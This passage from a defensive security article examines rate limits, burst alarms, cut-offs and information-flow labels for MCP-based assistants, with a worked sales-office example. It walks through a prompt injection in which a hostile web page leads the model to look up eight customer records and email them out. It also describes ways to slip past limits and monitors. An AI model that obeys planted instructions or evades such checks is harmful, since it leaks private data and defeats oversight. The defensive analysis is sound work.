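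An unusually busy day will still exceed any limit fitted this tightly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that too small a budget makes the agent useless and too large a budget removes the protection. It proposes referring the request to the owner when the budget runs out. In the sales office, a manager could approve extra lookups for the year-end mailing, which seems better than loosening the limit permanently to accommodate one afternoon a year.

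The owner should also work backwards from the harm. Suppose the office decides that it could bear to lose M = 500 records. Rearranging the bound gives

r ≤ (M/v − B)/T.

At fifty records per call, 500 records amount to ten calls. A full bucket already allows ten, so r would have to be zero. If the developer limits each search to ten records, the allowance becomes fifty calls, and over thirty minutes r can be as high as 1.3 a minute, or 80 an hour, which is four times what the salesperson needs. Returning fewer records is usually the less disruptive change, since the salesperson rarely wants fifty customers at once.

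Guan's version of the token bucket can charge more than one token for an expensive action. The office could use this to charge one token for each record returned, which would make the bound B + rT records however large the search. But the limiter has to decide whether to allow a search before it knows how many records will come back. In the system that Chen and colleagues describe, a gateway reserves the maximum possible cost before each model request and refunds what the request didn't use. The same method should work for customer records.

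For some tools, a single call can do serious harm. One email can carry the whole customer list as an attachment, and one command can delete the database. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a related case in a formal model of an AI agent. The user approves a reply, and the approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains, which is in effect an allowance of one call. An injected instruction can use that allowance to send private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply the user wanted to send. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the injected message fails unless its text is the same. The office should require approval for each specific call to a tool like this or remove the tool, and a rate limit is a poor substitute for either.

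The remaining quantity, T, depends on how quickly somebody stops the loss, since a rate limit only slows it. Thirty minutes may be realistic on a weekday morning. If an attack starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until six on Monday morning, T is sixty hours. At ten lookups a minute, that allows 36,010 calls, and even the tighter setting of twenty an hour allows 1,210.

A second limit over a longer period helps here. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI limits its customers' requests per minute and per day, and refuses any request that exceeds either limit. If the office added a cap of 100 lookups a day, the weekend attacker could make at most 400 over four calendar days, though a patient attacker could come back every day.

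The strictest version is an allowance that never refills. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up the cost of using a model, tests presets that stop an agent after a total of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls. With r = 0, the bound is vB however long the attack lasts. For the fifty-record search, that is 500 records under the strict preset and 1,500 under the relaxed one. However, the cap would also stop a long, legitimate task, and it gives no protection if the attacker can start again with a new count.

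### Counting by server, tool, user or credential

A rate limiter needs a rule for which calls to count together. The office could keep one count per server, tool, user or credential, and these choices protect against different problems.

| One count for each | What it limits well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Everything that leaves one data source, whichever tool or person asked for it | One heavy user can block colleagues, and harmless tools share an allowance with dangerous ones |
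| Tool | A dangerous tool, which can have a small allowance of its own | Two tools that return the same records have separate allowances, and an attacker can use both |
| User | One person's assistant taking everybody's share | An attack that reaches many users' assistants gets many allowances |
| Credential | What someone can do with one stolen key | An application with several keys has several allowances |

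Limits on users and credentials do less against prompt injection than one might expect. The injected calls carry the salesperson's own credentials, so they count toward the same limit as the salesperson's calls. The office has to set that limit high enough for the salesperson's ordinary work across all the servers. A limit on the email tool alone can be much tighter, because few people need to send a hundred messages an hour.

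Counting requests separately for each pairing of a credential and a network address can unintentionally weaken a rate limit. OpenPort requires this method, and its reference software allows each pairing 240 requests in sixty seconds. An attacker who uses one stolen credential from ten addresses can therefore make 2,400 requests a minute, although Zhu and colleagues present the address as an added protection. A further quota on each application would close this gap, but OpenPort only recommends one. Even from a single address, an attacker making 240 lookups a minute could copy the office's 4,000 records one at a time in about 17 minutes. The default is meant for a whole application and is far too generous for a tool that returns customer data.

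A rate limit shared among several servers also lets one bad server block the others. Suppose the office gives the assistant sixty calls a minute for everything, and the web-fetching server answers each request with an error and a suggestion to try again. The model keeps retrying until it has used up the allowance, and the limiter then blocks every lookup and email. The attacker has disabled two other servers without sending either of them a message. Chen and colleagues defend against three attacks, one of which uses false errors to set off loops of this kind.

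Separate limits for each server can keep a loop on one server from using up the calls available to another. Lin (2026), in *Secure MCP Tool Calls with Guardrails and Rate Limits*, a vendor's blog post about its AISIX gateway, gives the example of an agent limited to 120 calls a minute overall, with at most 100 to a server of operating manuals and at most 10 to a payments server. Each call must fit within both the overall limit and the server's own. If the agent gets stuck in a loop on the manuals, it can use only 100 calls, which leaves 20, enough for all 10 allowed to the payments server. If the overall limit were 100, the same loop could block payments completely.

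An overall limit that exceeds the sum of the individual limits restrains only servers that have no limit of their own. If it is lower than that sum, the servers compete for the shared allowance. An owner who wants a low overall limit therefore has to accept that one busy server may sometimes delay the rest.

Lin also warns against relying on the caps that many AI platforms place on model text. A tool call passing through the gateway uses none of that allowance, so the cap does not limit it. But if the model and the tools share a key and the model uses up the allowance, the gateway refuses tool calls as well, which would block the office's lookups.

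An injected instruction can also make the model waste the database server's own budget, so that the salesperson's next lookup fails. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* treats this as an attack on availability, not a failure of safety, and recommends investigating any budget that runs out during an unrelated task. That seems right for the sales office, which would rather lose its lookups for an hour than its customer list, but a hospital pharmacy might reasonably take the opposite view.

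### Separate processes keep separate counts

Rate limits and process isolation interfere with each other. A limiter is easiest to put inside the server, where it keeps its count in memory that no other process can read. If two copies of the database server are running, each starts with a full bucket and can't read how many calls the other has allowed. With m copies, the bound on stolen records becomes m × v(B + rT).

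This can happen in an office without any attacker. Under the stdio transport, every host starts its own copy of each local server. If twenty salespeople run the assistant, twenty copies of the database server query the same database. Each copy's limiter enforces a maximum of 310 calls in half an hour, so together they allow 6,200. An attacker who slips bad code into an update of the web-fetching server may well reach all twenty laptops at once.

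*Rate Limiting Security Audit Results* (2025) describes tests that the developers of an MCP server for telling the time ran on their own rate limiter, which was set to five requests. Three parallel connections got fifteen requests through. Reconnecting also reset the count, so three connections made one after another got eighteen through. The developers first treated these results as vulnerabilities, but a day later they reclassified them as expected behaviour because stdio gives each connection its own process. The same document still calls parallel connections "trivial to exploit" and rates the overall risk as high.

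A person using a clock server on a laptop is its only caller, so a separate count for each process is enough. For a database that many processes share, the same design sets no fixed limit on total calls, because anyone who can open another connection gets another allowance. The developers recommend a gateway or an external store for such cases.

Remote servers have a similar problem. *Beta feature*, a documentation page from the log-search software company Splunk, describes rate limits for its MCP server. An administrator can set one limit for all tool calls and another for each tool, over fixed one-minute windows. By default there are no limits. Each node, or machine in an installation, keeps its own count. A limit of 100 calls a minute on three nodes may therefore allow 300 if traffic spreads evenly, and up to 600 in the seconds around the turn of a minute.

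The July 2026 revision of MCP may make this more common. Each request is now self-contained, so an operator can send consecutive requests from one client to different machines. That would split the client's count even if the client did nothing unusual.

The simplest fix is to divide the allowance among the copies. Each of the m copies gets a bucket of B/m and a refill rate of r/m, which restores the original bound without shared memory. But a busy copy refuses calls while the others are idle. The operator also has to cap the number of copies, or the attacker can start more.

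The more flexible repair is to keep the count in one place outside the servers. In Guan's design, many limiter processes share Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Sharing the count allows a classic programming error. If two limiters read a count of 31 at the same moment and each adds one, both write 32 instead of 33. An attacker who sends many calls at once would benefit from this error. Guan avoids it by reading, checking and updating the count in a single script that Redis runs without interruption.

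The store can still lose recent counts if a machine fails or the network splits. Guan accepts this, arguing that losing a few counts is better than refusing all legitimate traffic. For a public website that limits requests to protect its capacity, that is probably the right choice. When the limit is meant to cap how much an attacker can steal, each lost count allows the attacker an extra call, so the office might prefer to refuse lookups until the store recovers.

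Like a shared cache, a shared store also connects processes that the office deliberately separated, so the servers should have no access to it. A compromised server with write access could refill its own bucket or empty other servers' buckets. If the limiter runs as a separate program and only it can change the counts, the memory boundary between the servers stays intact.

After a reconnection, the new process must also continue the old count. Muruaga proves a related result: when agents delegate tasks to sub-agents, the limit on total damage holds along the whole chain only if each sub-agent's count includes what its parent has already used. Chen and colleagues similarly give each part of a task a single allowance, which retrying or replanning does not renew.

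### Tests of working limiters

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's actions before they reach the user's computer. In one of its fourteen tests, a script sent 35 requests in sixty seconds to run a command, against a rate limit of 30. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and its log recorded the same totals.

The result confirms that the limiter counts correctly and can block a call, but it does not show that the limit stops attackers. The script sent its calls straight to AgentWall, with no model or adversary, and did not try to reconnect or switch to another tool. Most attackers also need far fewer than thirty commands a minute, because one command can delete a folder or upload a key.

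In *MCP Guardian*, Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues (2025) similarly tested a program that screens calls to MCP servers. They called a weather tool 100 times in quick succession with a limit of five, and the program refused the excess. They conclude that this stops denial-of-service attacks from an overactive or compromised model, which is fair for a single flood through a single credential. They also acknowledge that the program cannot fully protect against a compromised server, and that separate quotas become hard to maintain when several models share one instance of the program.

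Both programs add little delay. MCP Guardian raised the median time for a call from 25.1 to 28.9 milliseconds, an increase that covers checking credentials, scanning for malicious patterns and writing logs. AgentWall took 0.2 milliseconds on average to reach a decision.

In a better test of containment, testers would tell the attacker the limits in advance, allow a fixed time, count the records that leave, and compare that count with the bound. If an attacker in the sales office's half-hour got more than 20 lookups past a limiter with a bucket of 10 and a refill of 20 an hour, then some calls were bypassing the limiter or it was miscounting them.

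## The case for burst alarms and automatic cut-off

A rate limit slows an attack but doesn't stop it, so even ten lookups a minute is enough to copy the sales office's whole customer list over an unattended weekend. An alarm shortens T, the time until somebody steps in. If a program detects the unusual rate after five minutes and automatically disconnects the database server, the attacker gets about fifty lookups, even if the office is empty.

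People who favour alarms can also argue that a limiter wastes information. It refuses the excess calls but takes no further action, even if it has been refusing them since midnight. No salesperson needs six hundred customer records an hour on a Saturday, so the rate alone is good evidence that something is wrong.

### The virus throttle

The idea is older than AI agents. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), tried to stop computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an ordinary machine makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has used recently. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

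*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through immediately. When the list is full, connections to any other address join a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest connection in the queue, along with any others to the same address.

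A worm fills this queue quickly, and in the 2002 design a growing queue meant longer delays for the worm. Twycross and Williamson noticed that ordinary users' queues rarely held more than a few connections, so they treated a long queue as a sign of infection. When 100 connections were waiting, the throttle blocked all new connections from that machine.

Researchers tested the throttle on an isolated network. A test worm that attempted 20 connections a second made five before the throttle stopped it after 5.44 seconds. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, after a quarter of a second and one connection. The quarter-second figure is hard to reconcile with the scanning rates the researchers give for Nimda, 200 connections a second in the text and 120 in the results, because the queue would take at least half a second to fill at either rate. Still, the throttle stopped the worm far sooner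 than any person could have reacted.

In early tests, Twycross and Williamson replayed a large amount of traffic recorded on Hewlett-Packard's internal network, and the throttle did not flag any legitimate traffic as a worm.

The throttle's gentle first response is worth copying. If it delays a legitimate connection, the user waits a second or so and may not notice, and only a long queue triggers the cut-off. The throttle also measures what a program tries to do. The sales office's alarm should likewise count refused calls as well as accepted ones. If it sat behind the rate limiter and counted only accepted calls, it would register about ten a minute however many the attacker attempted.

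However, the throttle could distinguish attacks from normal use more easily than an MCP alarm can. Twycross and Williamson report that normal use often produces no more than one connection a second to a new machine, while their worms attempted between 20 and 850. A hijacked assistant makes its calls through the same model as an uncompromised one and at about the same speed, so an attack might only double or triple the usual rate.

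Counting new destinations could help here too. The office could count only lookups of customers whose records nobody has opened this month. This would probably separate a thief from a busy salesperson better than counting every lookup, because a salesperson often returns to the same accounts, while someone copying the customer list needs a different record every time.

### False alarms from a simple threshold

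Suppose a larger company runs 20 MCP servers, each of which receives an average of four calls a minute, day and night. The company sets an alarm to fire whenever a server receives at least 12 calls in one minute, three times the average.

If the calls arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a minute follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly n calls is

P(n) = e⁻⁴ × 4ⁿ / n!

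Adding the probabilities for 12 and above gives 0.000915, or about one minute in 1,100. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each server will set off about 1.3 false alarms a day, and the 20 servers together will set off about 26.

Someone who investigates 26 false alarms a day will soon stop looking carefully. If the alarm triggers an automatic cut-off, the company gets 26 outages a day. Raising the threshold to 16 calls a minute reduces false alarms to about one a week, but an attacker can then bring a server's total to 15 calls a minute without triggering the alarm.

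Agents make this worse because their calls come in bursts rather than independently. Suppose each server receives one task a minute on average, and each task makes four calls at once. The average is still four calls a minute, but three or more tasks in the same minute now set off the alarm at 12 calls. That happens in 8% of minutes, which means 116 false alarms a day for each server and about 2,300 for the company. To get below one a day per server, the company would have to raise the threshold to 24 calls, six times the average.

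An alarm that counts tasks instead of calls avoids much of this, but only the host knows which calls belong to the same task. Setting different thresholds for different hours is easier. Nobody in the sales office should be looking up customers at three in the morning, so an alarm at night could fire on the third lookup, though a salesperson working late would occasionally set it off.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two signs of trouble together. Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a post published by Datadog, describes rules for the company's own monitoring product. One rule detects unusual numbers of calls to a particular MCP server. Another detects sudden increases in failed or unauthorised calls, which may mean that an attacker is probing for a weakness. Mooney suggests combining the first rule with one that detects unusual arguments in the calls.

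In the company with independent calls, suppose a second alarm also fires falsely in one minute out of 1,100. If the two alarms were unrelated, they would fire together about once in 41 days across all 20 servers. They would coincide more often in practice, because a busy minute is likely to contain more errors and odd requests. Requiring both alarms can also miss an attack that produces only one of the signs, such as a long series of ordinary lookups.

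Mooney also recommends a list of servers for the alarm to ignore, such as those in test environments. This reduces unneeded alerts, but a test server with a copy of real customer data should not be on the list.

### Adding up the excess

A simple threshold looks at each minute on its own. Ten calls in a minute may be ordinary, but ten calls a minute for half an hour are not. A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running total, S, of the calls above an allowance. After each minute, it updates the total with the rule

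S = max(0, S + x − k),

where x is the number of calls in that minute and k is the allowance. The alarm fires when S reaches a chosen level.

In this example, k is 7, halfway between the normal four calls a minute and an attack at ten, and the alarm level is 15. In a normal minute, x − k is −3, so S falls by up to three but never below zero. A single minute with 12 calls adds five, and two quiet minutes remove it. If the rate rises to ten a minute and stays there, S climbs from zero by three every minute and sets off the alarm at 15 after five minutes, while the simple alarm at 12 never fires.

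The simple alarm misses this attack because the rate is exactly ten calls in every minute. An attacker could keep the rate that steady when the office is empty. If the attacker instead adds six calls a minute to ordinary traffic, which varies randomly, the total reaches 12 in about a fifth of minutes, so the simple alarm would usually fire within five minutes as well.

The cumulative sum's more dependable advantage is that it produces far fewer false alarms. With independent calls at four a minute, a standard bound on random walks gives no more than about two a year across all 20 servers, compared with 26 a day for the simple alarm. Clustered calls still cause false alarms. When one task a minute makes four calls at once, the cumulative-sum alarm fires falsely five or six times a day on each server, compared with 116 times for the simple alarm.

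The owner can raise the alarm level to reduce false alarms further, but detection will be slower. At a level of 30, the same attack at ten calls a minute would take ten minutes to detect. S never grows while calls per minute stay at or below k, so lowering k makes the alarm sensitive to slower attacks. If k falls to the normal average or below, however, S will drift upwards even when nothing is wrong.

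Both alarms can run together with little overhead, since each needs only a few numbers per server. The simple threshold detects a sudden flood within a minute, and the cumulative sum detects a moderate rise that continues. The same rule also works for spending if x is the cost of each minute's calls.

### How ClawSentry uses a burst

Some monitors treat a burst as one piece of evidence among several. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe a program that checks an agent's actions before they run and can allow them, block them or hold them for review. By default, it looks for three kinds of burst within a session:

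| Calls | Period | Effect on the session-risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to one tool | 5 seconds | Sets it to 2 |
| 20 to one tool | 60 seconds | Raises it to at least 1 |
| 60 in total | 60 seconds | Raises it to at least 1 |

Operators can change all of these numbers. ClawSentry combines the session-risk rating with ratings for the danger of the action, the trustworthiness of the agent and any signs of prompt injection. In the high-security settings for the benchmarks, session risk has a weight of 0.25 and the danger of the action 0.40. A score of 0.50 counts as medium risk, 1.20 as high and 1.80 as critical.

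If a trusted agent takes an action with a danger rating of 2 and there is no sign of injection, the action scores 0.80, which is medium. If the agent has also just called one tool ten times in five seconds, the burst adds 0.50, raising the score to 1.30, which is high. The burst alone would be just enough for a medium score. Slower bursts, which are rated 1, add 0.25, which alone is too little for medium. The score mainly determines how closely ClawSentry examines the action, and separate rules can block the most dangerous actions regardless of score.

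ClawSentry sensibly treats a burst as weak evidence. An assistant comparing a dozen documents for a legitimate task may well open them all within five seconds, and ClawSentry would not disconnect it for that. But ClawSentry also rates a plain read of an ordinary workspace file as low risk before it calculates the score, unless other evidence counts against the read. Someone stealing such files in bulk could therefore trigger the burst rule with little effect.

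ClawSentry as a whole did well in tests with malicious skills (skills are packages of instructions and code that agents load). On one benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%, depending on the agent. The figures for unprotected agents came from the benchmark's publication.

These results provide little evidence about burst alarms. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, but they did not remove the burst rules. Removing the review of packages before first use raised attack success by 11.0 percentage points, and removing the memory of previously refused actions raised it by 6.6. Many of the attacks also probably needed only a few calls, so they may not have triggered a burst alarm.

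### Behavioural fingerprints

If rate is weak evidence, an alarm could watch for other changes in behaviour. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a fingerprint based on an agent's last 20 tool calls. It records how often the agent uses each tool, how varied the arguments are, and how the gaps between calls are distributed. The alarm measures how far the fingerprint is from normal, adjusting for how much each feature usually varies and which features change together.

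Shavit built the test sessions from logs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Shavit invented twelve users, each with their own pace and typical mix of tasks. To simulate a hijacking, Shavit replaced one or two tasks in a session with runs that contained planted instructions.

The fingerprints barely worked. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless calls raised an alarm, they caught 7% to 12% of hijacked calls, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. A different method, which compared each call with a plan made from the user's request, caught 76% at the same false-alarm rate.

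An injected email may be just one call in a window of 20, and its timing and choice of tool look much like those of any other email. Fingerprints did somewhat better when a different person took over the simulated session, because that person's tasks were consistently different, but the best version still caught only 24% of calls. A 5% false-alarm rate per call would also be far too high for everyday use, since a server that receives four calls a minute would produce 288 false alarms a day.

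The sessions were synthetic and the agent was a 2024 model, so another deployment could produce different numbers. The test also used short hijackings. An attacker copying 4,000 customer records would change the mix of tools much more than one planted email does, and Shavit's results do not rule out detecting that with fingerprints. They are good evidence against relying on fingerprints to detect small attacks, which a burst alarm would also miss.

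### From an alert to a suspension

Suppose an attacker makes ten lookups a minute, each returning one record, and the cumulative-sum alarm fires after five minutes. The owner has to decide in advance what happens when it fires. The table gives the total number of lookups if nobody steps in for thirty minutes, or for a sixty-hour weekend.

| Response to the alarm | Lookups in 30 minutes | Lookups in 60 hours | Cost of a false alarm |
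|---|---|---|---|
| Send an alert and do nothing else | 300 | 36,000 | Somebody's time |
| Slow lookups to one a minute | 75 | 3,645 | Delays for the salesperson |
| Suspend the database server | 50 | 50 | No lookups until someone restores it |
| Suspend the agent | 50 | 50 | No lookups, web pages or emails |

An alert on its own helps only if someone acts on it, so it may be enough on a weekday morning but does almost nothing at the weekend. Slowing the calls down is the closest option to the virus throttle's first response, and the salesperson might not even notice the slowdown from a false alarm. Over a weekend, however, the attacker still gets 91% of the customer list. Slowing is useful mainly because it gives somebody more time to arrive.

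Suspending the database server stops the theft of further records but leaves the hostile web-fetching server connected. The burst appears at the database because the model sends its calls there, and the source of the planted instruction can't be identified from the call count. The model also still has the fifty records in its context window and can send them out through the email server. Suspending the agent prevents this. A less disruptive compromise is to suspend the database and outgoing email together, which lets the salesperson keep using the assistant for other work.

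The investigator should then read what entered the context window just before the burst. If they reconnect the database without checking this, the same page or tool description may trigger the attack again.

Process isolation makes partial suspension easier, because the host can stop one server without crashing the others. The host should also refuse new calls to that server, because clients using the stdio transport are supposed to restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Killing the process from outside might therefore interrupt the attack only briefly.

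### Blocking repeated requests

In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) argues for blocking over alerting. The protocol gives each request a risk score that depends partly on what the agent has done recently, and can approve the request, refer it for review or refuse it. It also has a cooldown, during which it refuses an agent's requests without scoring them.

In one experiment, an agent made 500 financial requests, each valid on its own. Agent Control Protocol, which takes the agent's history into account, approved two automatically, began referring requests for review after three actions, and refused them after eleven. A system that used the same scoring but ignored the agent's history approved all 500.

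This clearly shows what memory adds, but it is less clear that the result is desirable. Nothing in the requests themselves distinguishes a theft from a company paying 500 suppliers, so the protocol would stop both. An organisation that makes large batches of payments would need a separate arrangement, such as having a manager approve the whole batch in advance.

Fernandez also tested the effect of adding up an agent's activity across unrelated work. In an earlier version, many harmless requests in one context raised the risk score for valuable requests elsewhere, so the protocol refused requests it should have approved. The revised version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. In a further test, this removed the interference, and the protocol still refused repeated requests within one context at the same point as before.

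The narrower count also lets attackers get more requests approved before review. When several agents made the same requests for one resource, each could get two approvals before review began, so twenty agents could get forty. That may be acceptable for customer lookups but not for large payments. A second count of requests for the resource across all agents would limit the total.

In another experiment, Fernandez showed that an attacker who knows the scoring rules can avoid refusals altogether. A monitor that tracked how often the protocol's limits took effect detected the change three batches of requests before that figure collapsed. An unexplained lack of refusals may therefore deserve attention in a system that normally refuses some requests every day. It would be of little use to the sales office, where weeks might pass without a refusal.

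### Lockdowns that an attacker triggers

An automatic cut-off gives an attacker a new way to cause harm without stealing anything. The attacker can use the hostile page in the sales office to tell the assistant to look up thirty customers. If the model complies, the alarm will disconnect the database for everyone who depends on that server.

Cut-offs that count refusals can be even easier to exploit. If the office suspends the whole agent after three refused calls in ten minutes, an attacker can shut it down just by getting the model to request a forbidden file three times. This works even when the access controls correctly refuse every request.

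If an attacker who can get the model to make those calls could also use it to take the customer list, losing the assistant for an hour is better than losing the list. But if the owner has already given the database server narrow permissions, and each search returns little of value, there may be nothing worth stealing. In that case, the most serious harm the attacker can cause is to trigger the lockdown that the owner set up.

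After the fourth lockdown in a week, the office may also raise the alarm's threshold or turn it off. An attacker who understands the alarm might trigger lockdowns deliberately until this happens, then start the real theft.

The owner can reduce the damage by suspending as little as possible. If the trouble came from a web page, it may be enough to suspend the conversation that contains the page and let the salesperson start another. The host should also block the page until somebody has checked it, because the new conversation might fetch it again. If the instruction is in a tool description, the office has to disconnect the server that supplied it, because the host may load that description into every conversation.

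Separate counts like those in Fernandez's revised protocol also help. If harmless calls to the web-fetching server cannot raise the email server's risk score, an attacker cannot use them to block email. The attacker would have to get the model to call the email tool instead.

Automatic expiry weakens a cut-off by turning it back into a rate limit. If a suspension ends after ten minutes, an attacker can make fifty lookups in five minutes, wait ten minutes, and begin again. That is 200 lookups an hour, enough to copy all 4,000 customer records in twenty hours, before the weekend is over.

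Doubling the suspension each time restores most of the protection. If the first lasts ten minutes, the second twenty and the third forty, the attacker gets only 450 lookups in sixty hours. A salesperson who sets off one false alarm still gets the database back in ten minutes. But longer suspensions would also help somebody trying to keep the office locked out, so a manager needs to be able to end one early after finding and removing the cause.

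## The case for controlling the messages between servers

An attacker can get past a sandbox, a rate limit and a burst alarm with a handful of ordinary calls, because none of these defences checks where a message's contents came from. Servers that share no memory still share the model's context window, so text from one can influence the calls the model makes to the others. Supporters of message controls therefore think the context window is the connection that most needs guarding.

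In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) trace the problem to MCP's design, which carries data and instructions in the same channel, as natural language. They compare this to the early telephone network, which "phone phreaks" could control by playing the right tones, because control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a programmer can send a database a query separately from the name to search for, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model, however, reads everything as one sequence of text. Its developers can train it to distrust instructions in tool results, but training only makes it less likely to follow them.

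### The attack step by step

The salesperson again asks the assistant to find the contact at Harlow Ltd, check Harlow's website for the new address and email the renewal offer. This time, each server runs in its own well-configured sandbox.

1. The model looks up Harlow through the database server, which returns one record.
2. The model asks the web-fetching server for Harlow's page. The hostile server returns the genuine page with an added paragraph, which claims that Harlow's auditors need the contact details and renewal prices of eight other customers and gives an address to send them to.
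3. The host adds the page to the context window, where the model reads it alongside the salesperson's request.
4. The model treats the paragraph as part of the task and writes eight more calls to the lookup tool. The database server returns eight records.
5. The model puts the records into an email and calls the email server, which sends it.
6. The model sends Harlow the renewal offer, and the salesperson sees the expected confirmation.

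| Event | Why the sandbox allows it | Why the access rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The web-fetching server returns the altered page | The server touches no forbidden file or website | The salesperson asked for the page |
| The database server returns nine records in total | The server reads only its own database | The salesperson may open any customer's record |
| The email server sends the records out | The server contacts only the mail service | The salesperson may write to outsiders |

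The nine lookups also fit within the office's rate-limit bucket of ten. The calls contained no sign that a web page had prompted them, so the database server had no basis for refusing any of them.

Disconnecting the hostile server would not remove the weakness. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, even when the tool works correctly and the agent had a good reason to call it. Its tests plant instructions in emails, files and database content. A stranger could type the same paragraph into the enquiry form on the sales office's website, and the database server would later return it as a customer's comment.

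### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. Someone without the program's authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

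Hardy's compiler could be fixed by requiring the user to hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then write the output using the user's permission instead of its own, so it couldn't write to a file the user isn't allowed to write to. Krakauer and Schaad argue that no equivalent fix exists for a language model, because its response to the same input can vary and nobody can inspect its reasoning.

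The assistant's problem is also harder to solve than the compiler's. The salesperson has permission to look up customers and send email, so checking those permissions wouldn't stop the request. The database server would need data showing that an outsider wrote the text that led to the request. An MCP tool call doesn't include that data, and the model may not be able to supply it reliably.

The Model Context Protocol's security guide uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a login flaw that lets an attacker exploit consent a user previously gave to a proxy server. Fixing that flaw does not protect against the attack on the sales office.

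### Tool descriptions carry the same risk

A hostile server can also put its instructions in a tool description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, and the model may follow them even if it never calls the tool.

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by malicious servers into twelve categories and built working examples of each. A tool's description can impersonate another tool, change the order of the model's actions, collect more information than the tool needs, or lead the model to choose the attacker's tool. For example, the web-fetching tool could list "customer record" as an input, supposedly to find the right page. The model would then send Harlow's record to the hostile server in the call itself, without any email.

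Even a server's name can mislead. In one of their examples, a malicious server calls itself "official-paypal-server" and sits beside the genuine "paypal-mcp-server".

The July 2026 revision of MCP could let a poisoned tool description spread further. A server can now mark its tool list as public, which allows shared caches to store it. In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) warns that, until the cache entry expires, a poisoned description in it reaches every client that uses the cache.

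### State handles that injected text can read

The revision also put more valuable text into the context window, namely the state handles that the model now passes back to servers. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives handles no special type, so they appear to the model and the host as ordinary strings such as bsk_a1b2c3.

Suppose the office's database server is a remote service with many customers, and its export tool saves a list of records and returns the handle exp_7f3a. An injected instruction could lead the model to put that handle into a web address and fetch that address through the hostile server. The attacker, who has an ordinary account with the same service, then submits the stolen handle to the service. If the service checks only that the handle exists, it gives the attacker the office's export.

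Tying each handle to the logged-in user, as the protocol's security guide recommends, prevents this. When the attacker sends exp_7f3a, the server looks for it only among the attacker's own exports and finds nothing.

But injected text could still get the salesperson's own assistant to open the export and email the contents, which is the confused deputy problem again. To prevent this, the host has to check what prompted the call as well as who made it.

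Some servers have no login, so they can check only whether the caller has the handle. Alexander recommends giving those handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Körbächer expects many tool authors to use a raw database ID instead. If the exports are numbered 1041, 1042 and so on, an attacker can guess a handle without reading one.

Alexander argues that handles increase exposure without creating a new class of vulnerability. Session identifiers could leak too, and the official Python kit accepted one without checking that it belonged to the user making the request. Popular servers such as GitHub's and Notion's already returned identifiers for the model to reuse. An automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers found that only 2.5% stored application data by session, so relatively few had to change. These are fair points, but a remote server's session identifier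 travelled in an HTTP header, which the model did not normally read, whereas a handle is in the conversation, where injected text can direct the model to it.

### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, is the most developed remedy. The host or a gateway attaches a label to each piece of data, combines labels when data mixes, and refuses any call that would send the data somewhere its label forbids. Confidentiality rules stop secrets from reaching people who aren't allowed to read them, and integrity rules stop untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

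Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When a context with label (R, t) takes in new data with label (R′, t′), its label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Only people allowed to read both pieces of data may read the mixture, and the mixture is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. Here is how the label changes as the assistant reads:

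| After the assistant reads | Who may receive the data | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Harlow's record | Office staff and Harlow | Trusted |
| Harlow's web page | Office staff and Harlow | Suspicious |
| Another customer's record | Office staff | Suspicious |

The attacker's address is not in R after the first record arrives, so the host blocks the stolen email no matter how convincing the added paragraph was.

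The same calculation can block the salesperson's legitimate work. If the model has already looked up another customer, R contains only office staff and the host refuses to send Harlow its own offer. If the office also requires a trusted context for outgoing email, reading Harlow's website is enough to block the offer. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never clear either kind of block, because each new label is either the same as the old one or narrower.

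Labelling the whole context is crude, but finer labels are hard to keep accurate. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each result with the trust domain of its server, then comparing the label on every argument with the clearance of the server receiving it. This works well when the model copies a value. But the injected paragraph can lead the model to look up a customer whose name it found elsewhere, and the argument then contains no text from the hostile page. The framework would also track how data from one server influences requests to another, which requires following the model's reasoning.

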